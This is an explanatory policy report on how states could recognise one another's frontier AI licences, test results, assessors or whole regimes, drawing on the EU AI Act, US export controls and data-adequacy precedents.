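# Mutual recognition and equivalence decisions between national AI licensing regimes

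## Licences, recognition and the AI rules that exist today

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model near the limit of current capability. Laws often define these models by how much computing power was used to train them. A licence is permission that a developer must get from a public authority before training, releasing or selling such a model, and that the authority may later withdraw. Developers usually launch a model in many countries at once. If several of those countries had licensing laws, each would have to choose between reviewing the model itself and accepting another country's review.

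No government has yet agreed to accept another's licence for a frontier model, and few have anything that could properly be called a licence. Regulators in other fields have long had to decide when to rely on foreign rules and oversight. Aviation authorities accept foreign aircraft certificates, bank supervisors rely on the supervisor in a foreign bank's home country, and the European Commission decides which foreign rules on finance and personal data are good enough for EU purposes.

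In an invented example, State A has a licensing law for frontier models. Its authority tested Model M, mainly for how much it might help hackers and people trying to make biological weapons, and then licensed it on the conditions that the developer monitor for misuse and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The developer now wants to sell Model M in State B, which has its own licensing law. State A is the licensing state. State B becomes the recognising state if it accepts State A's licence in place of its own review.

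### What a licence does

Under a licensing law, an act is unlawful until the authority permits it. The developer therefore has to show that its model meets a standard, and the model stays off the market while the authority decides. The authority can attach conditions to a licence, such as the monitoring and reporting duties on Model M, and may revoke it if the developer breaks one. Revocation normally involves notice, reasons and a chance to appeal.

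A disclosure duty may require a developer to publish a safety plan or report an accident, and officials can fine a developer that stays silent or lies, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. Voluntary testing lets officials examine a model before release, but the developer may release it whatever they find. The distinction between voluntary and compulsory schemes is less clear when the government has other powers it could use, because a company may then find it hard to refuse testing.

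### Recognition, equivalence and harmonisation

Driving licences show the difference between mutual recognition and an equivalence decision. When a new resident arrives with a foreign licence, the host country could make her take its own driving test. It could instead sign a treaty under which each country honours the other's licences. This is mutual recognition, an agreement in which each state accepts the other's approvals, test results or assessors. Without a treaty, the host country's transport ministry could study how the other country examines its drivers and conclude that the results are safe enough. This is an equivalence decision, one state's judgment that another's rules and supervision achieve what its own are meant to achieve. Great Britain does roughly this, and keeps a list of designated countries whose licences new residents may exchange for a British one without a further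 test. An equivalence decision is usually unilateral, so the state that made it can usually withdraw it alone. The European Commission makes similar judgments in its adequacy decisions, which find that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely.

Harmonisation means making the rules the same, as when two countries adopt one driving test. Under recognition and equivalence, countries assume that their rules differ and decide whether the differences matter. The approaches are often combined. For example, EU members issue driving licences to common minimum standards and also honour one another's licences. But harmonisation alone does not prevent a second review. States A and B could adopt identical tests for Model M, and State B could still insist on running them itself.

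The main benefit of recognition is that it saves time. Under the testing framework of June 2026, US officials can ask for up to 30 days with a model. If five states each took 30 days in turn, Model M would wait 150 days, and its developer might have a successor ready by then. Parallel reviews would cut the wait to 30 days, but the developer would have to give an unreleased model to five authorities with different security arrangements, and each authority would need staff able to test it. Recognition lets State B rely on State A's specialists and use its own to review whatever State A left out. State A also benefits, because its review gives its companies access to foreign markets.

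State B gives up control when it recognises State A's licence. State A's authority chose which dangers to look for. It examined hacking and biological weapons, so if State B also worries about the manipulation of voters, nobody has checked Model M for that. State B also loses leverage, because a developer answers a regulator's questions most readily when it needs that regulator's approval to reach its customers. After the licence is granted, State B depends on State A to notice and act on broken conditions, even though the people whom Model M harms in State B have no vote in State A. A developer with a choice of authorities may also go to the most lenient one whose licence other states will accept. This practice, which may be called licence shopping, is familiar to regulators in other fields.

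### AI regimes in late 2026

The table shows who must act under each of the main regimes, when, and who could stop a release. "Operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model, and laws usually measure a model's size by counting them.

| Regime | Who must act | Before or after release | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework (June 2026) | Nobody by law; developers may take part | Before, for up to 30 days | Nobody under the framework itself |
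| US export controls | A company that receives a Commerce Department order | Either | The Commerce Department, for foreign users |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Both | The European Commission, which can restrict or recall a model but grants no prior permission |
| China's filing rule | Providers of public generative AI services that could sway opinion | Before launch | The Cyberspace Administration |
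| California's S.B. 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Publication by release, incident reports after | No official; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Publication and incident reports | No official; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| UK testing | Nobody by law; developers agree to it | Mostly before | Nobody |

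The United States matters most here because the leading developers are American, and its position is also the hardest to classify. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

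Ten days later the Commerce Department made the AI developer Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who confirmed that the letter came from Commerce. *License to Model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that no US government had previously used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

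The legal tool was a licensing power, although it covers supply to foreigners and not release as such. HSF Kramer placed the episode alongside the department's growing use of "is informed" letters, in which it tells one named exporter that one named product now needs a licence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* accordingly described Commerce as dropping "the licence requirement". Commerce let a small group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the commerce secretary wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity, and that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the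 company fell short. Those terms work much like the conditions on Model M's licence.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that this was licensing. It relied heavily on what happened next with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. On 26 June OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached the same verdict in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The newsletter Transformer, in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, called the result the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after the fact. The order's explicit disclaimer counts against this view, and the evidence for a standing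 system amounts to one order against one company and one request to another. The framework also has a large gap because it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, as Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In October the White House and leading companies added a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, described as a path toward self-regulation.

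On balance the critics are right about the largest American developers, which now have good reason to wait for official approval. But a foreign regulator would gain little from that approval. The administration finalised its framework in August, and CBS News reported in September that it was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed unknowns including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If State A worked this way, State B would have no published standard to compare with its own and no reasoned decision to read.

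Anthropic complained that US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours probing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It said the US government then acted on verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that exposed only minor, already known software flaws. Anthropic is an interested party, and the government's letter gave no details against which to check its account. Still, the voluntary testing left the Commerce Department free to act days after launch, even though US officials had taken part. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Foreign customers had no part in the testing or the government's decision. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its lost access.

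The European Union has statutory powers over AI models but does not require permission in advance. Under the AI Act of 2024, a developer must notify the Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ training operations, the threshold above which it is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, impose fines and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirmed that the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. It also lets the Commission set aside particular requirements of the Act for certain products where other EU product law gives "an equivalent level of protection". This equivalence test compares EU laws only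 with each other. For general-purpose models, the Act does not provide a way for the Commission to accept a foreign licence in place of a developer's duties.

California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of 2025, are disclosure laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks, including six US state bills, the EU's code of practice and a set of voluntary company commitments. All nine include a written safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks, and steps to reduce them. Two regulators could reasonably begin a comparison with these measures, but the frameworks differ in ways that matter to a recognising state. The EU's rules cover a model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, but California's do not. The state bills define catastrophe by thresholds such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, while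 the EU also counts violations of rights and large-scale manipulation. CSIS also found no agreement on independent testing. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both S.B. 53 and the RAISE Act before enactment, and the EU's Act does not require it, but Illinois's S.B. 315 does. A regulator elsewhere that relied on compliance with California's law might therefore have only the developer's own assessment. California's law does allow one kind of equivalence, through a clause on accepting comparable federal rules.

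China's filing requirement comes closest to a licence in its timing, because in practice companies complete the filing before they launch. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023) requires a security assessment and a filing from anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of the services that have completed the filing. The rule covers public services rather than models, so it does not apply to a company that uses a model only internally. The assessment concentrates on what the service might tell its users, including politically forbidden content. A Chinese reviewer would therefore find few of the answers they need in State A's tests for hacking and biological weapons, and State B would learn little about either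 danger from a Chinese filing.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is one of the strongest government testing teams, but no law obliges developers to give it access to their models. In February 2024 the government of the day, responding to its consultation on AI regulation, warned that binding measures could miss the real risks, date quickly and hold back innovation if they came too soon. In late 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham argued that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. Without such a law, British test results remain advice. State B could learn a good deal from them about Model M, but it could not accept them as a British approval.

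### What governments have agreed

By 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. The Call imposes no obligations. The signatories asked companies for safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution able to set standards and verify compliance. They wanted countries in all regions to have access to "trusted evaluation", which bears directly on recognition because a state without its own testers must rely on someone else's. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China,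 the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing.

Three of those absentees, France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a second text in Paris on 9 November, along with six other states and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The French presidency published it as the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories committed to comply strictly with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation by third parties.

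In the declaration, "recognized" applies to a standard, not an approval. A national authority could use the phrase to adopt a technical standard written by a foreign government or a private body, and then check for itself whether Model M meets it. The sentence does not call for State B to accept State A's conclusion that Model M meets the standard. Other parts of the declaration would help a state that wanted to go further. The signatories promised to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format, build a shared public repository, and make results more comparable through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links national testing bodies.

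The Manchester Compact is still a proposal. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. States could accept each other's independent checks, but the announcement did not include a commitment to do so. The Call, the Paris Declaration and the proposed compact therefore leave State B free to refuse Model M even if State A has tested it thoroughly.

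The clearest proposal for recognition came from Google, which in June published a plan for regulating frontier AI in the United States through a body modelled on FINRA, the industry organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, reported that the plan's long-run aim is reciprocity, in which each country would test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. This would help companies that sell worldwide, since one review at home would open every participating market. Thomas called reciprocity the durable solution, but for the near term he proposed that cloud companies could offer a foreign model to American customers only if the new US body had certified it, and that foreign developers would have no vote on the rules. If the United States were State B, Model M would go through a second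 review, whatever State A had decided.

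## What one state can accept from another: test results, assessors, licences or whole regimes

Under Google's reciprocity plan, each country would accept the approvals that other countries give to their own companies' models. State B could accept much less than that from State A and still save work. The arrangements in the table are ordered by how much trust they need, from least to most.

| What State B accepts | Who decides on Model M | What State B must check | What happens to Model M |
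|---|---|---|---|
| A test report from State A | State B's authority | The quality of the tests, and which version they covered | It needs a State B licence but skips some tests |
| An assessor based in State A | The assessor, under State B's rules | The assessor's competence and independence | It goes through State B's review without leaving home |
| State A's licence for Model M | State A's authority, subject to any veto State B keeps | State A's review of this model, and the licence conditions | It goes on sale in State B without a second review |
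| State A's whole regime | State A's authority | State A's law, staff and enforcement record | It goes on sale automatically, as does every later model that State A licenses |

### Test reports

A state can accept another state's test results and still decide for itself whether the risk is tolerable. Suppose State A's report records that Model M broke into four of 20 practice computer networks with its safeguards switched off. State A's authority thought that tolerable. State B's authority can accept the figure and still refuse a licence because its own limit is two.

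State B still has to confirm that the version on sale is the one in the report, because developers often change a model after testing. It also has to know whether the testers could switch off the safeguards, how long they had to test, and whether the developer paid them. State A did not test for voter manipulation, so State B would have to do that itself.

None of this saves much time if State B repeats State A's tests anyway. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical goods, bars participating countries from duplicating a test, and its testing bodies review one another's work (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). The aim is to stop governments from making approval more onerous or more political.

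AI testing is probably not ready for such a ban. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, warns that testers may reach different conclusions about the same model if they use different benchmarks and tasks. It recommends that countries start with shared methods and joint evaluations, and only "gradually explore" mutual recognition of results. Governments already accept one another's security certificates for ordinary computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement.

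### Assessors

An assessor is an organisation, often a private laboratory, that a government authorises to check products against its rules. If State B authorised a laboratory in State A, the laboratory would examine Model M under State B's law, including for voter manipulation, and State B would accept its certificate. The developer would not have to send an unreleased model abroad. Differences between the two countries' laws would not matter, because the laboratory would apply only State B's. But State B would have to be sure that the laboratory was competent and could afford to fail a large customer, and would need the power to withdraw the authorisation.

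The EU's AI Act allows foreign assessors to check some high-risk AI systems. These systems, which face the Act's strictest product rules, are those used where errors could seriously harm people, such as in hiring or law enforcement. Developers assess many of them themselves, including hiring tools, but outside assessors called "notified bodies", which member states designate, can check some others, such as certain systems that identify people by their faces. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, a foreign assessor may do the same work if the EU has concluded an agreement with the assessor's home country. The assessor must also either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, which are in Article 31, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

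The equivalence wording matters because Article 31 requires a notified body to be established under the law of a member state, which a foreign laboratory cannot be. The wording most naturally means that a laboratory with a different legal form can qualify if it is as independent and competent as a European one. The AI system must still meet the EU's own requirements, whoever checks it.

Recital 127, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, connects Article 39 to the EU's commitments under world trade law. According to *Recital 127*, a copy of the text published by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, the Commission should "actively explore" international instruments and pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. The recital is stricter than the article on one point, since it expects foreign assessors to meet the Act's requirements and does not mention equivalence.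 Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding, so the article's wording should prevail, and the Commission is encouraged to negotiate but has no deadline.

Neither provision would help Model M itself. The Act defines a conformity assessment as the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements for such systems, according to the annotated copy of the law at artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 39*). The duties for general-purpose models are in a separate chapter, and the Commission supervises these models without notified bodies, so a foreign body would have no assessment work to do. If a company in State A built a face-identification system on Model M, an authorised laboratory there could certify that system for the EU market, but the certificate would not cover the developer's duty to assess whether Model M helps people to make biological weapons.

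No agreement appears to exist under Article 39 yet, although the article has applied since August 2025. The EU is also behind in setting up national frameworks for conformity assessment, as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the July amendment to the Act, acknowledges. Legislators agreed to postpone the duties for high-risk uses, including biometrics, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a report on the negotiations. Other governments have little reason to negotiate agreements until their companies need certificates.

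Private networks already recognise assessors across borders without a treaty. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) link national accreditation bodies, which check that laboratories and certifiers are competent. Members agree to treat one another's accreditations as equal to their own, so a buyer in State B can have some confidence in a certificate from State A. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gives certification a central place in its plan for standards bodies, partly because companies do not know which assessors to hire.

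These networks would only partly help State B. Its regulator is usually free to ignore a private certificate, and each accreditation covers a particular kind of work. For AI, that work is often certifying a company's management system, meaning its procedures for developing and using AI. Such a certificate could show that Model M's developer keeps good records and assigns responsibility for risks, but not what Model M could help a hacker do.

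The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness to govern frontier AI, including one for mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. On that indicator, fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, reached the top two of five tiers. The researchers assigned tiers for each indicator by answering a total of 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country requires companies to report AI incidents, from public documents up to 31 August 2026. They did not give countries overall scores or rank them.

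Even that figure probably overstates how much recognition exists. A country can reach the second tier without accepting any foreign certificates. It needs to have cooperated with another country on an AI investigation, ruled on a foreign AI provider, and set up either a complaints channel or a review of foreign services. Membership of the ILAC or IAF arrangements counts only towards the top tier, and it need not relate to AI. However, the researchers recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence, which penalises governments that publish little.

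### A licence for one model

When State B accepts State A's licence for Model M, it stops applying its own rules to the main question of whether the model is safe enough to sell. Besides the licence, it therefore needs State A's reasons and test results, and must know what State A left out of its assessment. If State A did not test whether the model could manipulate voters, for example, State B could admit Model M on the extra condition that the developer run that test.

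State B must also examine the conditions attached to the licence. Model M's developer has to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but only to State A, so State B would want the reports too. It would also want notice if State A revoked the licence, and a rule on whether an updated Model M counts as the same model. States accept each other's certificates for individual aircraft under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, but only if the certificates meet international minimum standards. AI has no such standards, so State B would have to judge State A's.

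The advantage of going one licence at a time is that a mistake affects one model. The work, however, starts again with the next.

In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) proposed a network of authorities and evaluators that would give one another assurances about safety. They drew on a meeting of experts at Oxford, held when the UK government was preparing a bill on frontier AI. They wanted Britain to control the risks of models made elsewhere without trying to police every foreign developer. Under their proposal, British law would rely on credible foreign assurances where possible, and the government would keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency.

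They also suggested applying the law to any company whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. This would give the government a legal basis for acting against a foreign developer that it normally left to another authority, but the law would not cover companies whose models posed no such danger.

If State B had such a law, it would accept State A's assurance about Model M and intervene only if something went badly wrong. Relying on State A would then be less risky, because State B could correct some mistakes. But State B would still need testers good enough to recognise an emergency, and ordering a model's withdrawal does little once people have downloaded copies. The power also needs limits. In June 2026 the US government cut foreign users off from Fable 5 within days of its launch, on evidence that the developer disputed. If every member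 of a network could do that at will, developers would have little certainty. Caputo and colleagues accepted that no state could build the network alone.

Britain still has no such law. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the bill would have made companies' voluntary agreements to submit models for government testing legally binding. The chair of parliament's science and technology committee feared that ministers were delaying it to stay close to the Trump administration. In September 2026 the government declined to support an MP's bill to ban superintelligent AI, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was considering narrower measures on national security risks.

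### Certifying whole regimes

If State B accepts State A's whole regime, Model M enters State B without any review there. So does every model that State A licenses later, including models with abilities that nobody foresaw when State B made its decision. State B therefore has to examine State A's regime itself, including whether its law covers the right dangers, whether its authority can hire people who understand the models, and whether that authority has ever refused a licence to a powerful company.

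If 30 countries each asked those questions about the other 29, they would carry out 870 assessments. Trager and 11 co-authors, including two Microsoft employees, proposed replacing these assessments with a single certifying body, the International AI Organization.

The organisation would first agree minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. It would certify the country and leave the companies to national regulators. Under the proposal's sketch, a certified country would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold), the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. For Model M, State A would still do the testing and grant the licence.

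To enforce certification, each member country would pass a law barring AI products from uncertified countries and other goods made partly with uncertified AI. If State A lost its certificate, Model M could not legally go on sale in State B, however good State A's review had been. Members could also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.

The third step is to make those trade laws a condition of certification, after countries have had time to prepare. A country that kept good safety rules at home but went on buying from uncertified countries would lose its certificate.

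Trager and colleagues believe that this condition reverses, "to some extent", the usual problem with enforcing international agreements. If State C breaks an ordinary agreement, every member benefits when somebody punishes it, but whoever does so loses trade and may face retaliation. Each member therefore waits for the others, and State C goes unpunished. Under the plan, State B's law already contains the bar, which takes effect when State C loses its certificate, without any new political decision. To avoid enforcement, members would have to act together to change the rules, because a government that spared State C on its own would risk losing its own certificate.

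The qualification is needed because the plan moves the hard decision to the certifying body, which has to withdraw State C's certificate. If State C is a rich market or a close ally, other governments will lobby against withdrawal. The paper acknowledges that powerful countries have diverging interests in AI and could fight over the organisation's policy. It also concedes that the strict version would take more political will to launch, and that if a key state left, the other members could drop their trade bars in a cascade. In the plan's favour, it reports that a requirement to write enforcement into national law has worked for parts of international shipping.

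The import bar would also be hard to apply. Officials can stop a company from selling access to Model M, but they cannot easily stop people from downloading an open model. A customs officer also cannot tell by looking at a car whether an engineer designed its brakes with uncertified AI. Trager and colleagues point to timber, where certifiers follow wood from the forest to the shop because nobody can identify its origin by sight. They expect that software would require new kinds of export control.

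### Tying the certificate to chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed using chip export controls instead. The proposal is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries outside the agency's safeguards. An international AI agency would set standards and check compliance, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar participating countries from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

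The agency would monitor more closely than Trager's organisation, tracking individual projects, including companies and large computing clusters, and might eventually send inspectors. Belfield describes the difference as a matter of degree. In both plans the consequences would fall on a whole country. If the agency found State A's regime inadequate, Model M could stay on sale, but State A's developers would struggle to get the chips for Model M's successor.

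Chips are easier to control than software. Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, and a single company controls some steps in their production. A few governments could run the scheme, and buyers could not evade it for long by stockpiling, because new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive. Countries that had accepted strict rules would also have a motive to take part, since they would not want to supply a "compute haven" that undercut them.

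Belfield accepts that the scheme would encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and methods that need fewer chips. It would also divide countries into those allowed to have advanced AI and those that are not. He thinks large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent this. He expects US allies would probably start the agency without China. He also concedes that the case for the scheme would weaken if developers no longer needed ever more computing power to make better models.

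### Finding the first members

Trager and colleagues wrote in 2023 that national regimes combining liability with licensing, or something close to it, seemed likely to emerge within a few years. Few countries now have such a regime for a new body to certify. The World Internet Conference found that only five of its 24 countries had stable arrangements for controlling the deployment of AI, which include approval before release and the power to withdraw a system. Six had stable arrangements for reporting incidents. If the organisation opened now with demanding standards, it would have almost no members, but if it lowered them, State B would learn very little from its certificate.

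The founders would also have an advantage, because they would write the standards the body needs before it can certify anyone, probably with their own laws in mind. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of like-minded states could begin and admit others later, with board seats for countries that have no frontier developers. Belfield would start with joint work between national testing institutes and build up to inspections. He notes that the nuclear agency's early safeguards covered only research and small power reactors, and that it took 13 years to agree on its model for inspections. States are unlikely to have that much time to set up inspections for frontier AI.

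The more serious difficulty is giving the leading AI state a reason to join. Trager and colleagues argue that it would gain protection from unsafe models made elsewhere and access to a world market under consistent rules. But if State A is home to most of the best developers and State B bars their models, State B's own hospitals and software companies would have to use worse ones, so the ban might hurt State B more than State A. Belfield's chip controls do not solve this, because the United States is one of the few countries that control the supply of chips. The controls would put the most pressure on countries that import chips, which are not the ones with the most advanced models.

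A leading state would also worry about leaking secrets. Trager and colleagues try to address this by keeping international inspectors out of its companies and leaving inspection to the national regulator. But if a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, regulators would need to lower the threshold for licences, and explaining the change to an international body could reveal the discovery to rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving its reasons, but admit that this may persuade fewer people.

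So far the United States has shown little interest in having its system judged by outsiders. It signed neither the September call for control of frontier models nor the Paris declaration, and it has not published its testing framework. Its companies may be more interested, as Google's plan suggests. Pressure from them, or from several large markets acting together, seems more likely to change the government's position than the prospect of a certificate.

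### Bad licences in good regimes

A certificate for a country can also hide weak decisions about individual models. Trager and colleagues take one of their precedents from the US Federal Aviation Administration, which assesses whether a foreign country can supervise its airlines rather than assessing the airlines themselves. This is reasonable for aviation, where a foreign authority makes many decisions and its general competence is a good guide to most of them. An AI authority would license far fewer products, and a single bad licence could do enormous damage. State A might be strict with small developers but lenient with Model M because its developer is the country's largest company.

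Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, once compared its inspections to lift inspections, which inspire less confidence when the building's owner carries them out. A state is in the owner's position when it licenses its own national champion. Trager and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which an international organisation could monitor companies directly for any state that asked. This would suit small countries without their own testers, but the states with the strongest developers would be the least likely to ask.

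Licence shopping would also remain possible, because some certified countries would interpret the minimum standards more leniently than others. Trager and colleagues consider letting the organisation or a leading state inspect companies in other countries as a condition of trade, but warn that this would be controversial and might make the certificate less attractive.

State B could protect itself with less work by keeping some power over individual cases. In 2015, after an airliner crashed shortly after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh, the United Kingdom stopped flights to and from the airport there, although it and Egypt belonged to the same international safety system. State B could also require State A's authority to share its reasons and test results for each licence. There would be few frontier licences, so State B's staff could read every file, including Model M's, and raise objections before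 problems became emergencies.

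## How strict the test of equivalence is

To benefit from reading State A's files, State B's officials would need a standard to judge them by. The two countries' rules will differ, so State B has to decide how much difference it will accept. Under a line-by-line test, officials look for a counterpart in State A's law to each requirement in State B's. Under an outcome test, they consider whether State A achieves the same level of protection, even if by different means.

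Suppose State B requires two employees to approve any copying of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. State A has no such rule, but its authority hires professional hackers to try to steal the weights and refuses a licence if they succeed. State A would fail a line-by-line test on this point, but it could pass an outcome test, and its protection may be better than State B's.

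Officials can apply a line-by-line test by reading the foreign law, and the foreign government can see exactly what it would have to change. But that government can also pass by copying a law it does not intend to enforce. An outcome test needs evidence of results, which is scarce for frontier AI. The disasters that legislators most want to prevent are rare, so a country may have avoided them through luck rather than good rules.

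With either test, State B has to find out whether State A's rules are like its own, whether State A enforces them, and whether people in State B whom Model M harms can obtain redress in State A, such as a hearing and compensation. In other fields, the EU's test for personal data covers all three, its tests for financial rules concentrate on rules and enforcement, and the peer reviews of bank regulation cover only the rules.

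### Personal data

Before the European Commission makes an adequacy decision under Article 45 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), it must examine the foreign country's privacy rules, including those on passing data on to other countries, and the laws under which police and intelligence agencies can obtain data. It must check that an independent regulator exists, has adequate powers and functions effectively, and that people whose data arrives from the EU have enforceable rights and can take complaints to officials and to court. It must also consider the country's respect for the rule of law and its treaty commitments.

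In 2015 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set a demanding standard for "adequate" data protection in *Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner*, Case C-362/14. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could reach it. Facebook relied on a Commission decision from 2000, which accepted American companies that declared their compliance with a set of "Safe Harbour" privacy principles. The Court held that a foreign country must in fact ensure protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical, and may use different means if they work in practice.

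The test concerns outcomes, but it is strict. The Court ruled that the Commission had little discretion and that judges should review its adequacy decisions closely. It also held that self-certification by companies could be acceptable if officials had effective ways to detect and punish those that broke the principles. By that reasoning, State B could accept a developer's own safety assessment only if State A's authority checked such assessments and penalised false ones.

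The Court also treated two failings as especially grave. It held that a law compromises the essence of the right to private life if it gives public authorities general access to the content of people's messages, and the essence of the right to judicial protection if it gives people no legal remedy.

In 2020 the Court applied the same standard to Safe Harbour's successor, the Privacy Shield, and struck down the decision approving it, as it had done with Safe Harbour. The case was *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland and Schrems*, Case C-311/18, usually called Schrems II. Under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special American court approved surveillance programmes as a whole and did not check whether officials had chosen each target properly. The Court of Justice found that US law did not limit surveillance of foreigners to what was strictly necessary.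 It also found that the ombudsperson the US government had appointed in the State Department to handle Europeans' complaints was insufficient, because the ombudsperson reported to the Secretary of State and could not give binding orders to the intelligence agencies. After Schrems II, a complaints office must be independent and able to order a remedy to count as adequate redress.

American critics objected that the Court was holding the United States to a standard that European intelligence agencies do not have to meet, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Less than three months after Schrems II, the Court partly answered them by limiting the data that member states can make telecoms companies store for their security services. But the Court's limits mostly do not apply when a European agency collects data itself, without ordering a company to help. State B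 would invite the same objection if it criticised State A's licensing law for exempting military models when its own law also exempted them.

### Japan's supplementary rules

Japan obtained an EU adequacy decision by strengthening its privacy protections only for data from the EU. Officials from both sides identified where Japan's privacy law protected people less than the GDPR. In 2018 Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission adopted Supplementary Rules, which bind any company in Japan that receives data from the EU under the decision. The European Commission attached these rules to Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419 in January 2019, and Japan recognised the EU's protection on the same day.

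| Gap in Japanese law | Supplementary rule for data from the EU |
|---|---|
| The category of sensitive data left out sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership | Companies must treat this information as sensitive |
| People had no right to see or correct data that a company would delete within six months | People have these rights however long the company keeps the data |
| A company that received data did not clearly inherit the limits on its use | The company may use the data only for the purpose for which it was sent |
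| Companies could send data abroad under a looser Asia-Pacific certification scheme | Certification under that scheme is not enough |
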